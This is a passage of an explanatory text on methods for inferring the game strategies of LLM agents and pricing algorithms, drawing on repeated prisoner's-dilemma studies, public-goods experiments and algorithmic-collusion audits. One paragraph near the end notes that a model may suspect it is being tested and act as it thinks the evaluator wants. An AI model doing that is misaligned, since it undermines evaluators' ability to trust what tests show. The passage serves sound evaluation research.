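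Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, applied strategy frequency estimation to a newer model, GPT-5.2. In their laboratory experiment, most of the 234 people played against GPT-5.2 and the rest played against each other. Each person played seven games, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing. Some people could chat with GPT-5.2 before each game, some before every round, and some not at all.

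| Estimated share | People, no chat | GPT-5.2, no chat | GPT-5.2, chat before each game | GPT-5.2, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-defect | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always-cooperate | 6% | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 5% | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Punish for two rounds | 0% | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Slip rate | 16.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 3.4% |

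The estimates from games without chat are the most informative about GPT-5.2. Cooperation broke down in 64% of those games, and the person defected first in nearly all of these breakdowns, so GPT-5.2 often had to respond to a defection. Its low slip rate also makes each response stronger evidence of its strategy. By the formula above, one prompt retaliation favors tit-for-tat over always-cooperate by about 32 to 1 for GPT-5.2, compared with 5 to 1 for the people it played.

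Anwar and Georgalos attribute the different estimates for GPT-5.2 to the different histories it faced, not to a change in strategy caused by the chat before the game. They point out that the model opened with cooperation about equally often in every condition, although it was estimated to play grim trigger almost half the time with chat. Only the rounds after a defection help to tell the cooperative strategies apart, and those made up 46.5% of rounds without chat but only about 16% with it.

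The same problem affects the study's most striking claim about people. The study estimates that when people could chat before every round, 40% played tit-for-tat against another person, but against GPT-5.2 none did and 40% always cooperated. People may have trusted GPT-5.2 more than they trusted each other. But GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, so many of them never had to decide whether to retaliate.

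The strategy estimates can be partly checked against what the players said. When GPT-5.2 stated a rule in chat, it was a reciprocal or trigger rule in 98% of cases, and the estimates for the games with one chat beforehand put about 90% of its play in those categories. Chat messages predicted punishment less well. In the games with chat before every round, players who had threatened to punish did so only half the time when their partner defected.

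Another approach is to train a classifier to recognize strategies. Huynh and colleagues generated artificial records of always-cooperate, always-defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift, some with 5% of moves changed at random, and trained several programs to identify the strategy behind each. The best, a neural network that processes the moves in order, was right about 94% of the time on the noisy records. They then applied it to games between language models and kept only the cases where its confidence was above 90%.

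Every model's play received a mixture of strategy labels. The most common label for Llama 3.1 405B was win-stay lose-shift, at 46.5%, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet it was always-cooperate, at 31.7%. Always-defect was more common when the game was in Arabic or Vietnamese than in the other languages. The payoffs were the same in every language, so calculation from the payoffs alone wouldn't produce that difference.

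The 94% figure applies only to artificial players that follow one of the four strategies. It doesn't measure how often the classifier is right about a language model, which may follow none of them. The four also exclude grim trigger, which Pal and colleagues found for GPT-4o by questioning it directly. The classifier would have to give such a player another label, and 34.1% of GPT-4o's labels were win-stay lose-shift, which differs from grim trigger only after mutual defection. Huynh and colleagues also counted a record that fitted several strategies under each of them, so a game of unbroken cooperation adds to the shares of always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift.

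### Asking for the whole strategy

An evaluator can describe a rare situation to a language model and ask for its next move, rather than wait for the situation to arise. Researchers have tried something similar with people by asking them to write down a complete strategy, which a computer then plays in many games. Backhaus and Breitmoser object that this changes the incentives, because people have a reason to hedge when one choice governs hundreds of moves. Asking a model about each situation separately avoids that problem, because no answer commits it to later moves.

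Pal and colleagues questioned five models this way, as described earlier. The game had the usual payoffs, but the prompt called the moves L and R to avoid suggesting a familiar game. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

| Model | First round | After mutual cooperation | After only the model cooperated | After only the partner cooperated | After mutual defection | Closest strategy |
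|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay lose-shift, partly random |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

If the game never ends and players care only about their long-run average payoff, all five strategies are Nash equilibria when a model plays a copy of itself. If the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria.

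Claude's strategy shows how little this can matter. Against Forgiver, a player who always defects alternates between 5 points and 1, because Forgiver retaliates once and then cooperates after the mutual defection. That averages 3 points a round, the same as cooperating. But the 5 comes first, so defecting scores higher on average whenever the game might end. The advantage is only about 0.01 points a round when the chance of stopping after each round is 1%, but it rises to 0.67 points when the chance is 50%, and ignoring it then is a real mistake.

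The researchers tested whether the models noticed the difference by telling them that the game would end after each round with probability 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%. A model that calculates should become less forgiving as the chance of stopping rises. Claude gave the same answers every time. GPT-5 moved in the expected direction. After it had exploited its partner, it returned to cooperation in 43 of 50 trials when the chance of stopping was 1%, but in only 9 when it was 50%. Gemini opened with cooperation nearly every time at 1% and less than half the time at 50%. GPT-4o's willingness to cooperate after mutual defection went up and down without a clear pattern. (The paper's tables disagree about the exact counts for Gemini and GPT-4o.)

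Llama switched to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a chance of stopping, and kept to it almost exactly at all four levels of that chance. Grim trigger is an equilibrium even when the chance of stopping is 50%, the threshold worked out earlier for these payoffs. Gemini and GPT-5 adjusted to the chance of stopping as theory predicts, but their strategies were not equilibria at any of the four levels. An evaluator who checked only for equilibrium would therefore rate Llama above GPT-5, but checking only for a sensible response to incentives would reverse that ranking. The second check is better evidence of calculation, because a model can play an equilibrium strategy out of habit.

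Being open to exploitation didn't hurt Claude much in practice. Pal and colleagues ran simulated tournaments between the five models' strategies under 15 conditions, and Claude's came first in 12. None of the other strategies was set up to exploit it.

Direct questions have limits too, because the answers depend on how much history the prompt includes. When the researchers described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude no longer always cooperated after mutual defection. It defected in all 50 trials if the partner had exploited it in the round before the mutual defection. Against a partner that always defects, Claude with two rounds of history would cooperate only every third round, so the partner would average about 2.3 points in a long game instead of 3. Some of the apparent weakness in Claude's strategy was therefore due to the prompt describing only one round.

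Adding the sentence "Play like a pro" to the prompt also moved Claude close to win-stay lose-shift and turned Llama into a grim-trigger player. Repeating the same question 50 times doesn't reveal this sensitivity to wording. The researchers also chose settings that make the models' answers as predictable as possible, so 50 identical replies don't show that an agent running with more randomness would rarely make mistakes.

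A model might also behave differently in a real game than its answers suggest. The researchers had the models play each other in games of "at least" ten rounds, and every model cooperated in every round. These results match the answers, but they show only what the models do when nobody defects.

### Cooperating in a known last round

The same team's games of exactly ten rounds are a harder case. Each model played one game against every other model and one against itself. GPT-5 waited until the tenth round to defect in every game it played, and no other model defected at the end.

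Experienced people behave more like GPT-5. Aoyagi and colleagues report that in similar ten-round games, experienced players almost never cooperated in the last round. Where the payoffs favor cooperation, people gradually learn to cooperate more in the first round and less in the last.

The other four models made 24 last-round decisions in total and cooperated in all of them, so slips can't explain their cooperation. The remaining explanations are an error about the game, a norm or a commitment.

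Pal and colleagues also gave the models a single-round game and told them there would be no further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 trials. Gemini cooperated in 8 trials, and Llama cooperated in all 50.

Llama's behavior in the two tests fits a general norm of cooperating with partners who haven't defected, although it could also have misunderstood the payoffs. Such a norm doesn't explain the behavior of Claude or GPT-4o, which defected readily against a stranger. They may have failed to notice that round 10 was the last. The prompt said that the interaction would last 10 rounds and that this was round 10, but it didn't state that nothing would follow, and it asked for a single character with no explanation. GPT-5 was the only model the researchers explicitly set to a high level of reasoning, which also suggests that the others made an error. Gemini 2.5 Pro is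 some evidence against this, since it too reasons before answering.

Claude and GPT-4o could instead have been following a narrower norm, such as not betraying a partner who has cooperated nine times in a row. The single-round test can't rule this out, because the partner in that test had no history.

A commitment to cooperate until the end could also raise a player's score. Two players who make it earn 30 points each over ten rounds, while two copies of GPT-5 earn 28 each. But a player that cooperates to the end gets only 27 against GPT-5, which gets 32. The commitment therefore makes sense only if the partner is likely to do the same, or can predict the commitment and would respond by cooperating. The prompt's only description of the partner was "another agent", so commitment seems the least likely of the three explanations.

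Newer models have since replaced all five and may behave differently in the last round. An evaluator could learn more by stating in the round 10 prompt that this is the final round and the players will not meet again. If the model then defects, it had probably missed the significance of the round number. If it still cooperates, the evaluator could replace its partner with a stranger just before the last round. A model that was repaying its partner's cooperation should then defect. If it also cooperates with the stranger, the predictability test described earlier can help tell a well-reasoned commitment from a general norm.

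## Experiments that change the future, the audience or the stakes

Experiments can separate explanations that fit the same record of play. The evaluator keeps the immediate payoff of an act fixed, changes one thing that should matter under only one of the explanations, and sees whether the act disappears. For example, swapping a model's partner just before the last round changes only whom the model is dealing with, since the payoffs of that round stay the same.

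Telling a reputation strategy from a mistake often requires changing two conditions together. Suppose an evaluator offers the seller $12 in four situations, varying whether the seller has more sales to come and whether other buyers can see its answer. A reputation strategy gives the seller a reason to refuse only when both are true.

| | Other buyers see the answer | Nobody sees the answer |
|---|---|---|
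| More sales to come | Refuses | Accepts |
| No more sales | Accepts | Accepts |

A seller that likes to look tough would refuse whenever others are watching, even if it is about to close. An evaluator who changed only the audience could mistake this for a reputation strategy. A seller that habitually bargains hard whenever it has more business ahead would refuse in both situations in the top row. An evaluator who changed only the future could make the same mistake about this seller.

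### Kindness and confusion in people

Economists developed such designs partly to explain why people give money away in public-goods games. In a typical version, each of five people receives some tokens, which pay 1 cent each if kept. A token put into a shared pot instead pays half a cent to each of the five, so the giver loses half a cent while the group gains. Someone who wants only money does best by giving nothing. Nobody can give less than nothing, so any mistake such a person makes counts as altruism, as *Children's Altruism in Public Good and Dictator Experiments* points out.

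People might also give to encourage others to give later. The economist James Andreoni tested this with 35 participants, as his UCSD lecture notes describe. Fifteen stayed in fixed groups for ten rounds, while the other 20 kept changing groups. If giving were strategic, the fixed groups should have given more, but the people who changed groups gave significantly more. When Andreoni restarted the game, the fixed groups went straight back to their first-round level, so they hadn't just been learning that giving loses money.

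*Cooperation in Public-Goods Experiments* (Andreoni, 1995) separated the two remaining explanations for giving, kindness and confusion, by changing how participants were paid. In one version, people earned money according to their rank within the group. The total prize money was fixed, so giving couldn't make the group richer and could only lower the giver's rank. Anyone who still gave had probably misunderstood the game. In another version, participants saw their ranks but received the normal payments, because seeing a ranking might change behavior by itself.

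People gave about 44% of their tokens in the ordinary game, 23% when they also saw their ranks, and 13% when rank determined their pay. Confusion can explain the 13% they gave when rank determined pay, and the 10-point gap between the two versions with rankings is good evidence of kindness. The 21-point drop from the ordinary game to the version that only showed ranks is ambiguous, since seeing the ranks may have helped some people understand the game and made others competitive. Andreoni concluded that about half of all cooperation came from people who understood that giving nothing would earn them more.

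Houser and Kurzban (2002), in *Revisiting Kindness and Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, replaced the rest of the group with computers. Each participant knew that the other three players were programs with preset contributions, so giving could not help or influence anyone else. People still gave about 54% as much as they did in groups of humans.

An evaluator could do the same with an LLM agent by telling it that its partner is a fixed script and that nobody receives the script's points. Any cooperation that remains isn't a reputation strategy or concern for the partner. It could still be a habit or a general norm, so "confusion" would be too narrow a label.

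### Who made the offer

In the ultimatum game, people who reject a low offer may dislike the unequal split, or they may object to being treated badly by the person who proposed it. Sally Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, varied only who or what chose the split. Participants stated the least they would accept out of $10. Some believed the offer came from the person who would keep the rest, some from a third party with no stake in the outcome, and some from a random device.

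On average, they demanded at least $2.91 when the interested person made the offer, $2.08 when the third party did and $1.20 when the random device did. Most of the $2.91 therefore depended on who was responsible for the offer. A dislike of inequality, or confusion about the game, might account for the remaining $1.20.

Blount's result doesn't distinguish a desire for revenge from Aumann's idea of a general rule against letting others mistreat you. Either would make people more lenient toward a random device, because nobody has mistreated them.

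### Reputation in the laboratory

In both the public-goods and the ultimatum experiments, researchers had to infer what participants wanted. Colin Camerer and Keith Weigelt (1988), in *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, largely avoided this problem by paying different participants according to different rules. One borrower faced eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew what had happened with the earlier ones. A lender who refused a loan earned 10 points. A lender who made the loan earned 40 if the borrower repaid and lost 100 if the borrower defaulted. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying and 150 by defaulting. But the borrower had a one-in-three chance of being on a different pay scale, under which repaying always earned more than defaulting.

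A lender gains 40 if a loan is repaid, loses 100 if it isn't, and gets 10 by not lending, so it should lend only if the chance of repayment is at least 110/140, or about 79%. An ordinary borrower can keep lenders' estimate of that chance high enough by imitating the kind that always repays, much as the ordinary chain store imitates a tough one. In equilibrium, it repays every loan in the first three rounds, repays with probability 81%, 65%, 58% and 44% in rounds four to seven, and always defaults in the eighth and last round.

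Experienced participants behaved roughly this way, with loans common early on and defaults concentrated near the end. A taste for honesty wouldn't explain the late defaults, because it wouldn't fade as fewer lenders remained. The predictions fit better when Camerer and Weigelt assumed that lenders believed there was an extra 17% chance that a borrower who was paid to default would repay anyway. So participants brought their own beliefs about one another into the laboratory, even though the experiment controlled their payments.

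### LLM agents with and without a future

Tewolde and colleagues compared single and repeated play by Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public-goods game, a trust game and a traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, and if the prices differ, the seller who named the higher one pays $2 to the other.

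The models played each game once, repeatedly with the same partners, or repeatedly with changing partners whose recent record they could see. In one version with changing partners, they could also see how each partner's previous partners had behaved. Repeated games had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The table shows average payoffs, rescaled so that 0 is the payoff if everyone defects and 1 is the payoff if everyone cooperates.

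| Game | Played once | Same partners | Changing partners | Changing partners, longer record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

In single play, the five newer models defected almost every time, so an unconditional preference for cooperation can't explain why they cooperated with lasting partners. GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated about half the time in single play in every game except public goods. Cooperating with lasting partners was also profitable. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common, the average payoff rose to 0.99 with lasting partners and fell to 0.02 in single play.

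When partners change, the game lasts just as long, but any reward for cooperating has to come from a different player. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet, and they defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner that had just defected. A good record was therefore better than a bad one, but it brought little reward. A model that wanted only points had little reason to build a good reputation among these players, so the low scores don't prove that the models misunderstood reputation.

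Changing how long the game was likely to last had less effect than theory might suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma with a lasting partner, the average was 0.86, 0.77 and 0.84 when the chance of another round was 70%, 80% and 90%. This isn't strong evidence against calculation, because all three levels are above the 50% grim-trigger threshold for these payoffs, so cooperation can be an equilibrium at each of them. Comparing 40% with 60% would be a better test. But with changing partners and the shorter record, the average fell from 0.54 to 0.41 to 0.32 as the chance of another round rose, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a reputation strategy.

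The experiment also can't separate a reputation strategy from a preference for treating lasting partners well. A model with that preference would defect against a stranger and cooperate in a repeated game, even if it ignored later payoffs. Pal and colleagues found that most of their models cooperated in a known last round, which makes this possibility hard to dismiss. The prompts for repeated games also differed in telling the model that other players would see its moves and might respond to them, which is close to a hint.

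### Telling agents when the game will end

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, changed much less between conditions. In each period, two agents chose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ended the game. The best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, the second best was peace, the third was mutual attack, and the worst was being attacked without attacking. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but some agents knew this and others did not know how many periods there would be.

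Chupilkin ran 80 games in each condition, 20 with each of four models. The share of games that ended in an attack rose from 65% when the models didn't know when the game would end to 100% when they did. Claude Sonnet changed the most, from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in all 20, so it had no fixed aversion to attacking.

It is less clear whether the agents calculated well. Three quarters of the games with a known end were over in the first period, but the prompt only ranked the outcomes and gave no numbers. Suppose payoffs add up over time, and attacking alone is worth 5, a peaceful period 3 and mutual attack 1. If both agents will attack in period 10, an agent in period 9 gets 5 by attacking and 4 (3 + 1) by waiting, so it should attack, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period. If a peaceful period is worth 4.5 instead, waiting earns 5.5 and peace can last until period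 10. The ranking is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to determine whether attacking early is better. The agents may have applied a familiar lesson about games with known endings without checking whether it held here.

### Raising the stakes

Multiplying every payoff by the same number shouldn't change the behavior of an agent that wants only points, or of one that values its partner's points at a fixed fraction of its own, because the value of every option grows by the same factor. But an agent that follows a norm worth a fixed number of points should give it up once obeying would lose it more points than that. It therefore matters whether the agent follows the apparent norm more or less often as payoffs grow.

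*Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Huynh, Duy-Minh and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas played by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. The agents tried to minimize penalties, which were 2 each if both cooperated and 6 each if both defected. If only one defected, it received 0 and its partner received 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10 and used a classifier to label each agent's play.

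The share of always-defect fell from about 39% at the lowest stakes to 18% at the highest. GPT-4o's share fell from 49% to 21%, while Mistral's barely changed. A norm worth a fixed number of points would produce the opposite trend. Huynh and colleagues suggest that the models learned to cooperate more when more is at stake, either from human examples or from training meant to make them helpful. The models might also react to how the numbers look, treating 0.2 as trivial and 20 as serious. An evaluator could check this by writing the same stake in different units, such as 0.2 dollars and 20 cents.

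The paper contrasts these results with an evolutionary model in which always-defect reaches about 97% at the highest stakes. That model is a poor benchmark for a single agent because its players copy successful strategies, and larger payoffs make them more sensitive to differences in success. An individual that maximizes its own points has no such reason to change strategy when the stakes rise.

In a second experiment, with three smaller models and multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000, cooperation showed no steady trend. It was generally highest when the multiplier was 1 or 10, and in some cases it fell again at 100 and 1,000. Play also varied by language, with always-defect making up 34% of these models' play in Arabic and 10% in Vietnamese, even though the payoffs were identical. An evaluator should be slow to attribute a modest change in behavior to the stakes when translation alone produced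 differences that large.

### Explaining away a defection

An evaluator can also change how an agent interprets its partner's action without changing the payoffs or the future. Akata, Schulz and colleagues did this with GPT-4, an older model, in *Playing repeated games with large language models*. They paired it with a program that defected in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest.

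With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, continuing to defect earned GPT-4 90 points against a program that never retaliated, compared with 72 if it had gone back to cooperating. But the higher score alone doesn't explain the defections, because GPT-4 cooperated in every round with a program that always cooperated, earning 80 points when it could have had 100. When the researchers told it in advance that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, GPT-4 defected throughout. It may have passed up the extra points earlier because it hadn't been told that its partner would never retaliate.

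As mentioned earlier, GPT-4 resumed cooperating after being told that the other player could make mistakes, so its response to a defection was not completely fixed. But the statement may also have worked as a hint to forgive. A useful control would mention an irrelevant kind of mistake, such as the other player sometimes adding up its score incorrectly. If the agent also forgives a defection after reading that, it is probably responding to the word "mistake".

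Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 didn't change how it played in the last round or when they varied the chance of another round. It behaved like a grim-trigger player, but it didn't respond to the prospect of future rounds as a player using grim trigger as a calculated strategy would.

### When a model recognizes the game

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the prisoner's dilemma, so they may recognize it and repeat a textbook answer. Neutral wording helps, but a model can still recognize the game from its payoffs. Tewolde and colleagues left their games unnamed and labeled the actions A0 and A1. Akata and colleagues varied the letters, the order of the options and whether the payoffs were points, dollars or coins, and GPT-4 remained unforgiving in nearly every version.

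Researchers can also disguise a game as an ordinary situation, such as a cooking competition or a joint project. The story may introduce its own norms, because people expect more loyalty from a teammate than from a rival. It is therefore safer to use several stories with the same payoffs and look for behavior that appears in all of them.

Changing the rules tests for memorized play more directly. In *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) built pairs of games that looked alike but differed in one respect. In one pair, they kept the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma but renamed the actions "stag" and "hare". Those names come from the stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is the best response to a partner who cooperates. The stronger models played much as before, while Mistral Large became less consistent and adapted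 more slowly.

They also switched to the payoffs of the stag hunt. Many models became more cooperative, which is the best response if they expected their partner to cooperate. Versions of Claude 4 and DeepSeek R1 remained cautious. Hunting hare is also an equilibrium and avoids the risk of hunting stag alone, so their caution isn't necessarily a sign of memorized play.

In ordinary rock–paper–scissors, the equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Georgousis and colleagues tripled the points at stake when rock meets paper. If an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s, a player is indifferent between the three actions only if s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r, so the new equilibrium is 20% rock, 20% paper and 60% scissors. Many models still played the three actions in nearly equal proportions. An opponent who always played paper would win about two thirds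 of a point per round from them on average, so a habit from the ordinary game could lose them points.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested and behave as it thinks the evaluator would like. If it is equally suspicious in both versions of an experiment, comparing them still shows how it responds to the change, at least under test conditions. The comparison is less reliable if only one version sounds artificial. For example, a shopkeeper would not normally be told, "Nobody will ever find out what you chose." The evaluator could instead send the offer in a private message in one version and post it on a public page in the other. Similarly, the shop's closing date could appear in its calendar.

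### When the prompt changes too much

Even a small change to a prompt can have effects the evaluator didn't intend, just as displaying ranks changed how people behaved in Andreoni's experiment. The evaluator can check for such effects with a placebo, a sentence of similar length that shouldn't matter, such as a note that the shop has moved its front desk. If the seller's refusals change as much after the placebo as after the news that the shop is closing, the evaluator can't conclude that the seller was responding to the loss of future business.

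A comprehension check can show whether the agent understood the intended change. The evaluator can ask the agent what the good costs, how many sales remain and who will see its response to the offer. If a seller accepts a public offer that it thinks is private, its acceptance isn't evidence for or against a reputation strategy.

These questions are best put to a separate copy of the agent, because answering them can change its behavior. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a game in which two players gain by choosing the same option but prefer different ones. GPT-4's partner alternated between the options, and GPT-4 predicted the pattern correctly from the fifth round on but kept choosing its own favorite. When the researchers made it predict its partner's move before choosing its own, it began to alternate too, so asking for predictions during the game would have removed the behavior they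 wanted to explain.

The most convincing evidence is a change in behavior at the predicted point. If one refusal is enough to raise offers from $12 to $18, the seller should, by the earlier calculation, start refusing once the chance of another round reaches 25%. If it takes three refusals, that threshold rises to about 63%. An evaluator can state in the prompt how many refusals buyers need, vary the chance of another round, and see whether the switching point moves. A stray cue in the wording might make the seller refuse more often, but it is unlikely to move the switching point from 25% to 63%.

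## Forcing a deviation and watching the response: evidence from pricing algorithms

An evaluator can also keep an agent's circumstances the same but override one of its moves, so that the other agents have to respond to a move it wouldn't normally make. Economists have used this test, called a forced deviation, mainly to study software that sets prices.

Suppose two competing shops both charge well above the normal competitive price. Each may be holding back from undercutting because it expects the other to retaliate, or neither may have discovered that undercutting would be profitable. The sales records look the same in both cases because neither shop cuts its price. But in the first case a credible threat keeps prices high, while in the second the high prices are a shared mistake that a better-informed competitor could exploit.

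Shared mistakes of this kind do happen. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) discusses an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which algorithms kept prices above the competitive level even without memory of past play. A seller without memory can't punish a rival for what it did earlier, so the high prices probably came from a failure to learn.

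### Two Q-learning sellers and one forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues studied Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning seller keeps a table with a row for every situation and a column for every price it could charge. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit that would follow from charging that price in that situation. In their experiment, a situation is the pair of prices the two sellers charged in the previous period. Each seller can choose from 15 prices, so its table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells.

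After each period, the seller updates the one cell it has just used:

new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × highest value in the next situation's row).

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. At first the sellers choose prices at random, but over time they rely more and more on their tables. A finished table is a complete policy because it determines the seller's price in every state.

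Each unit cost a seller 1. The competitive price, at which neither seller could raise its current profit by changing its own price, was about 1.47. A monopolist owning both sellers would have charged about 1.93. After hundreds of thousands of periods, the sellers earned on average 85% of the extra profit that a monopoly would bring over competition.

Calvano and colleagues then forced one seller to cut its price for a single period, to whatever level would earn it the most in that period. Afterwards both sellers followed their tables again. The rival cut its price in the next period, and then both prices climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the forced seller lost more in the price war than it had gained from the cut.

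The researchers concluded that the sellers had learned to punish. They supported this with two further findings. First, the sellers priced almost competitively when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits, conditions under which threats can't work. Second, after a small forced price cut, both sellers priced even lower in the next period before recovering. The researchers argued that there would be no reason for prices to overshoot if the system were merely drifting back to its resting point.

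### Price wars that nobody provoked

Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price rises set off price wars as well, even though a seller that raises its price sends customers to its rival and so gives the rival nothing to punish. Some of their algorithms settled on outcomes worse than competition and penalized departures from those. They note that such behavior can be part of an equilibrium, but it makes the price war after a cut weaker evidence that the sellers were responding to cheating.

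Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, showed that the whole pattern of cut, response and return can appear when no system of punishment is holding prices up. In their example, two sellers choose between a high and a low price, and each follows a fixed rule:

| Prices in the previous period | Seller A now charges | Seller B now charges |
|---|---|---|
| Both high | High | High |
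| Only A's was low | Low | Low |
| Only B's was low | High | High |
| Both low | High | High |

Suppose both prices are high and an experimenter forces A to cut its price. Both charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after that. With the profits from the market above, A gains 0.030 from its cut and loses 0.115 in the following period. The cut is therefore unprofitable unless δ is below about 0.27, and the response looks just like a successful punishment.

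But if B cuts its price, A never responds, so B could undercut A in every period and earn 0.368 each time instead of 0.338. Prices stay high only because B hasn't tried this. An experimenter who forced only A to deviate would miss this, so it is worth forcing each agent to deviate in turn.

Den Boer and colleagues also trained pairs of Q-learning sellers 1,000 times with only these two prices. In about 43% of the pairs, both sellers ended up playing grim trigger or both ended up playing win-stay lose-shift, the only equilibria in that setting that involve punishment. But both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, so much of the high pricing occurred in pairs that had not reached either equilibrium.

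### Genuine and spurious collusion

In *Algorithmic collusion: Genuine or spurious?* (2023), Calvano and the same coauthors call collusion genuine if sellers keep prices high because undercutting would bring retaliation, and spurious if the sellers are missing a chance to earn more. One way to tell is to remove the sellers' memory, which makes retaliation impossible, or to set δ close to 0, which makes it irrelevant. If prices stay high anyway, the collusion is spurious.

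The outcome depended on how the sellers explored. Some programs start with unrealistically high profit estimates for every price and try each price until the results lower its estimate. These programs reached high prices even without a memory or when δ was close to 0. Programs that explored at random, like those in the 2020 experiment, priced close to cost under the same conditions. They earned more than 80% of monopoly profits only when they had a memory and δ was high.

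The 2023 paper also responds to Epivent and Lambin, whose result had circulated earlier as a working paper. It argues that punishing price rises is compatible with genuine collusion, because grim trigger also punishes them. But the paper finds it "puzzling" that sellers would learn this by trial and error.

Their comparison is good evidence that the high prices depended on memory and patience, which an ordinary failure to compete wouldn't require. It doesn't show that a seller would lose money by undercutting, because a smart competitor could plan several moves ahead instead of returning to its old policy after one cut.

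### The 2026 audit

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) calculated what such a competitor could earn in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in the same market, then switched learning off so every seller's table stayed fixed during the tests. The pairs' prices averaged about 0.67 on a collusion index where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price.

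Repeating the original test reproduced its result. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its own price in 1,013 pairs, and prices later returned to their earlier level in 1,006 pairs, or 98.2%. But when they forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival still lowered its price in 960 pairs, from about 1.78 to 1.51 on average, and prices then returned in the same way.

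In 914 pairs, prices return after a disturbance, whatever caused it, because all 225 possible situations eventually lead to the same long-run prices. Calvano and colleagues had found the same property in 92% of their sessions and treated it as a sign that the sellers restart cooperation.

Two fixed tables must eventually settle into a repeating pattern, so some pairs can be expected to return to their earlier prices even without learning. To measure how often this happens, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the same test on 1,024 pairs of tables filled with random values. These pairs returned in 70.4% of trials, taking 14 periods on average when they did. Trained pairs in a matching set of trials returned in 99.2%, taking 5 periods on average. A 70% return rate alone would therefore not be evidence of learning.

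The random tables do less to explain why the rival cuts its price in the first place. A seller that picked one of the 15 prices at random would go below 1.78 about 60% of the time, whereas the trained sellers did so in nearly every pair. One possible reason comes from a calculation by den Boer and colleagues. While a seller's rival is still pricing at random, past prices don't predict the rival's next price, and the best price in every situation is about 1.58. Sellers visit unusual situations mostly during that early phase, so their tables may still give a price close to 1.58 for those situations. Any unusual situation would then lead both sellers to set a low price, which would also explain the overshooting. This can't be the full explanation, because the trained sellers dropped somewhat further, to around 1.5.

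A seller that remembers only one period can still follow a clear punishment rule. The researchers checked this by writing two punishing policies by hand in a table of the same size. The first charged the competitive price whenever the rival's last price had been too low. The second did the same but then kept charging that price permanently, using its own last price to detect that it was already punishing. Against a rival that undercut for five periods, the first policy punished for exactly five periods and the second never stopped. Training hadn't produced a clear punishment rule, even though the table had room for one.

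The researchers next gave each seller an unfamiliar partner from another training run. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134. It fell about as far, to 0.138, when the two sellers came from pairs that had settled on the same price, so disagreement about the right price doesn't explain the drop. In the 2020 study, swapping partners also cut the sellers' extra profit, from 85% to about 20% of the monopoly gain, but those sellers continued to learn and recovered much of the loss over tens of thousands of periods.

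The sellers did no better with a partner that really would punish undercutting. When they were paired with a grim-trigger program that began by cooperating, 1,577 of the 2,048 sellers undercut it within four periods and never got cooperation back.

### Why one forced cut is not enough

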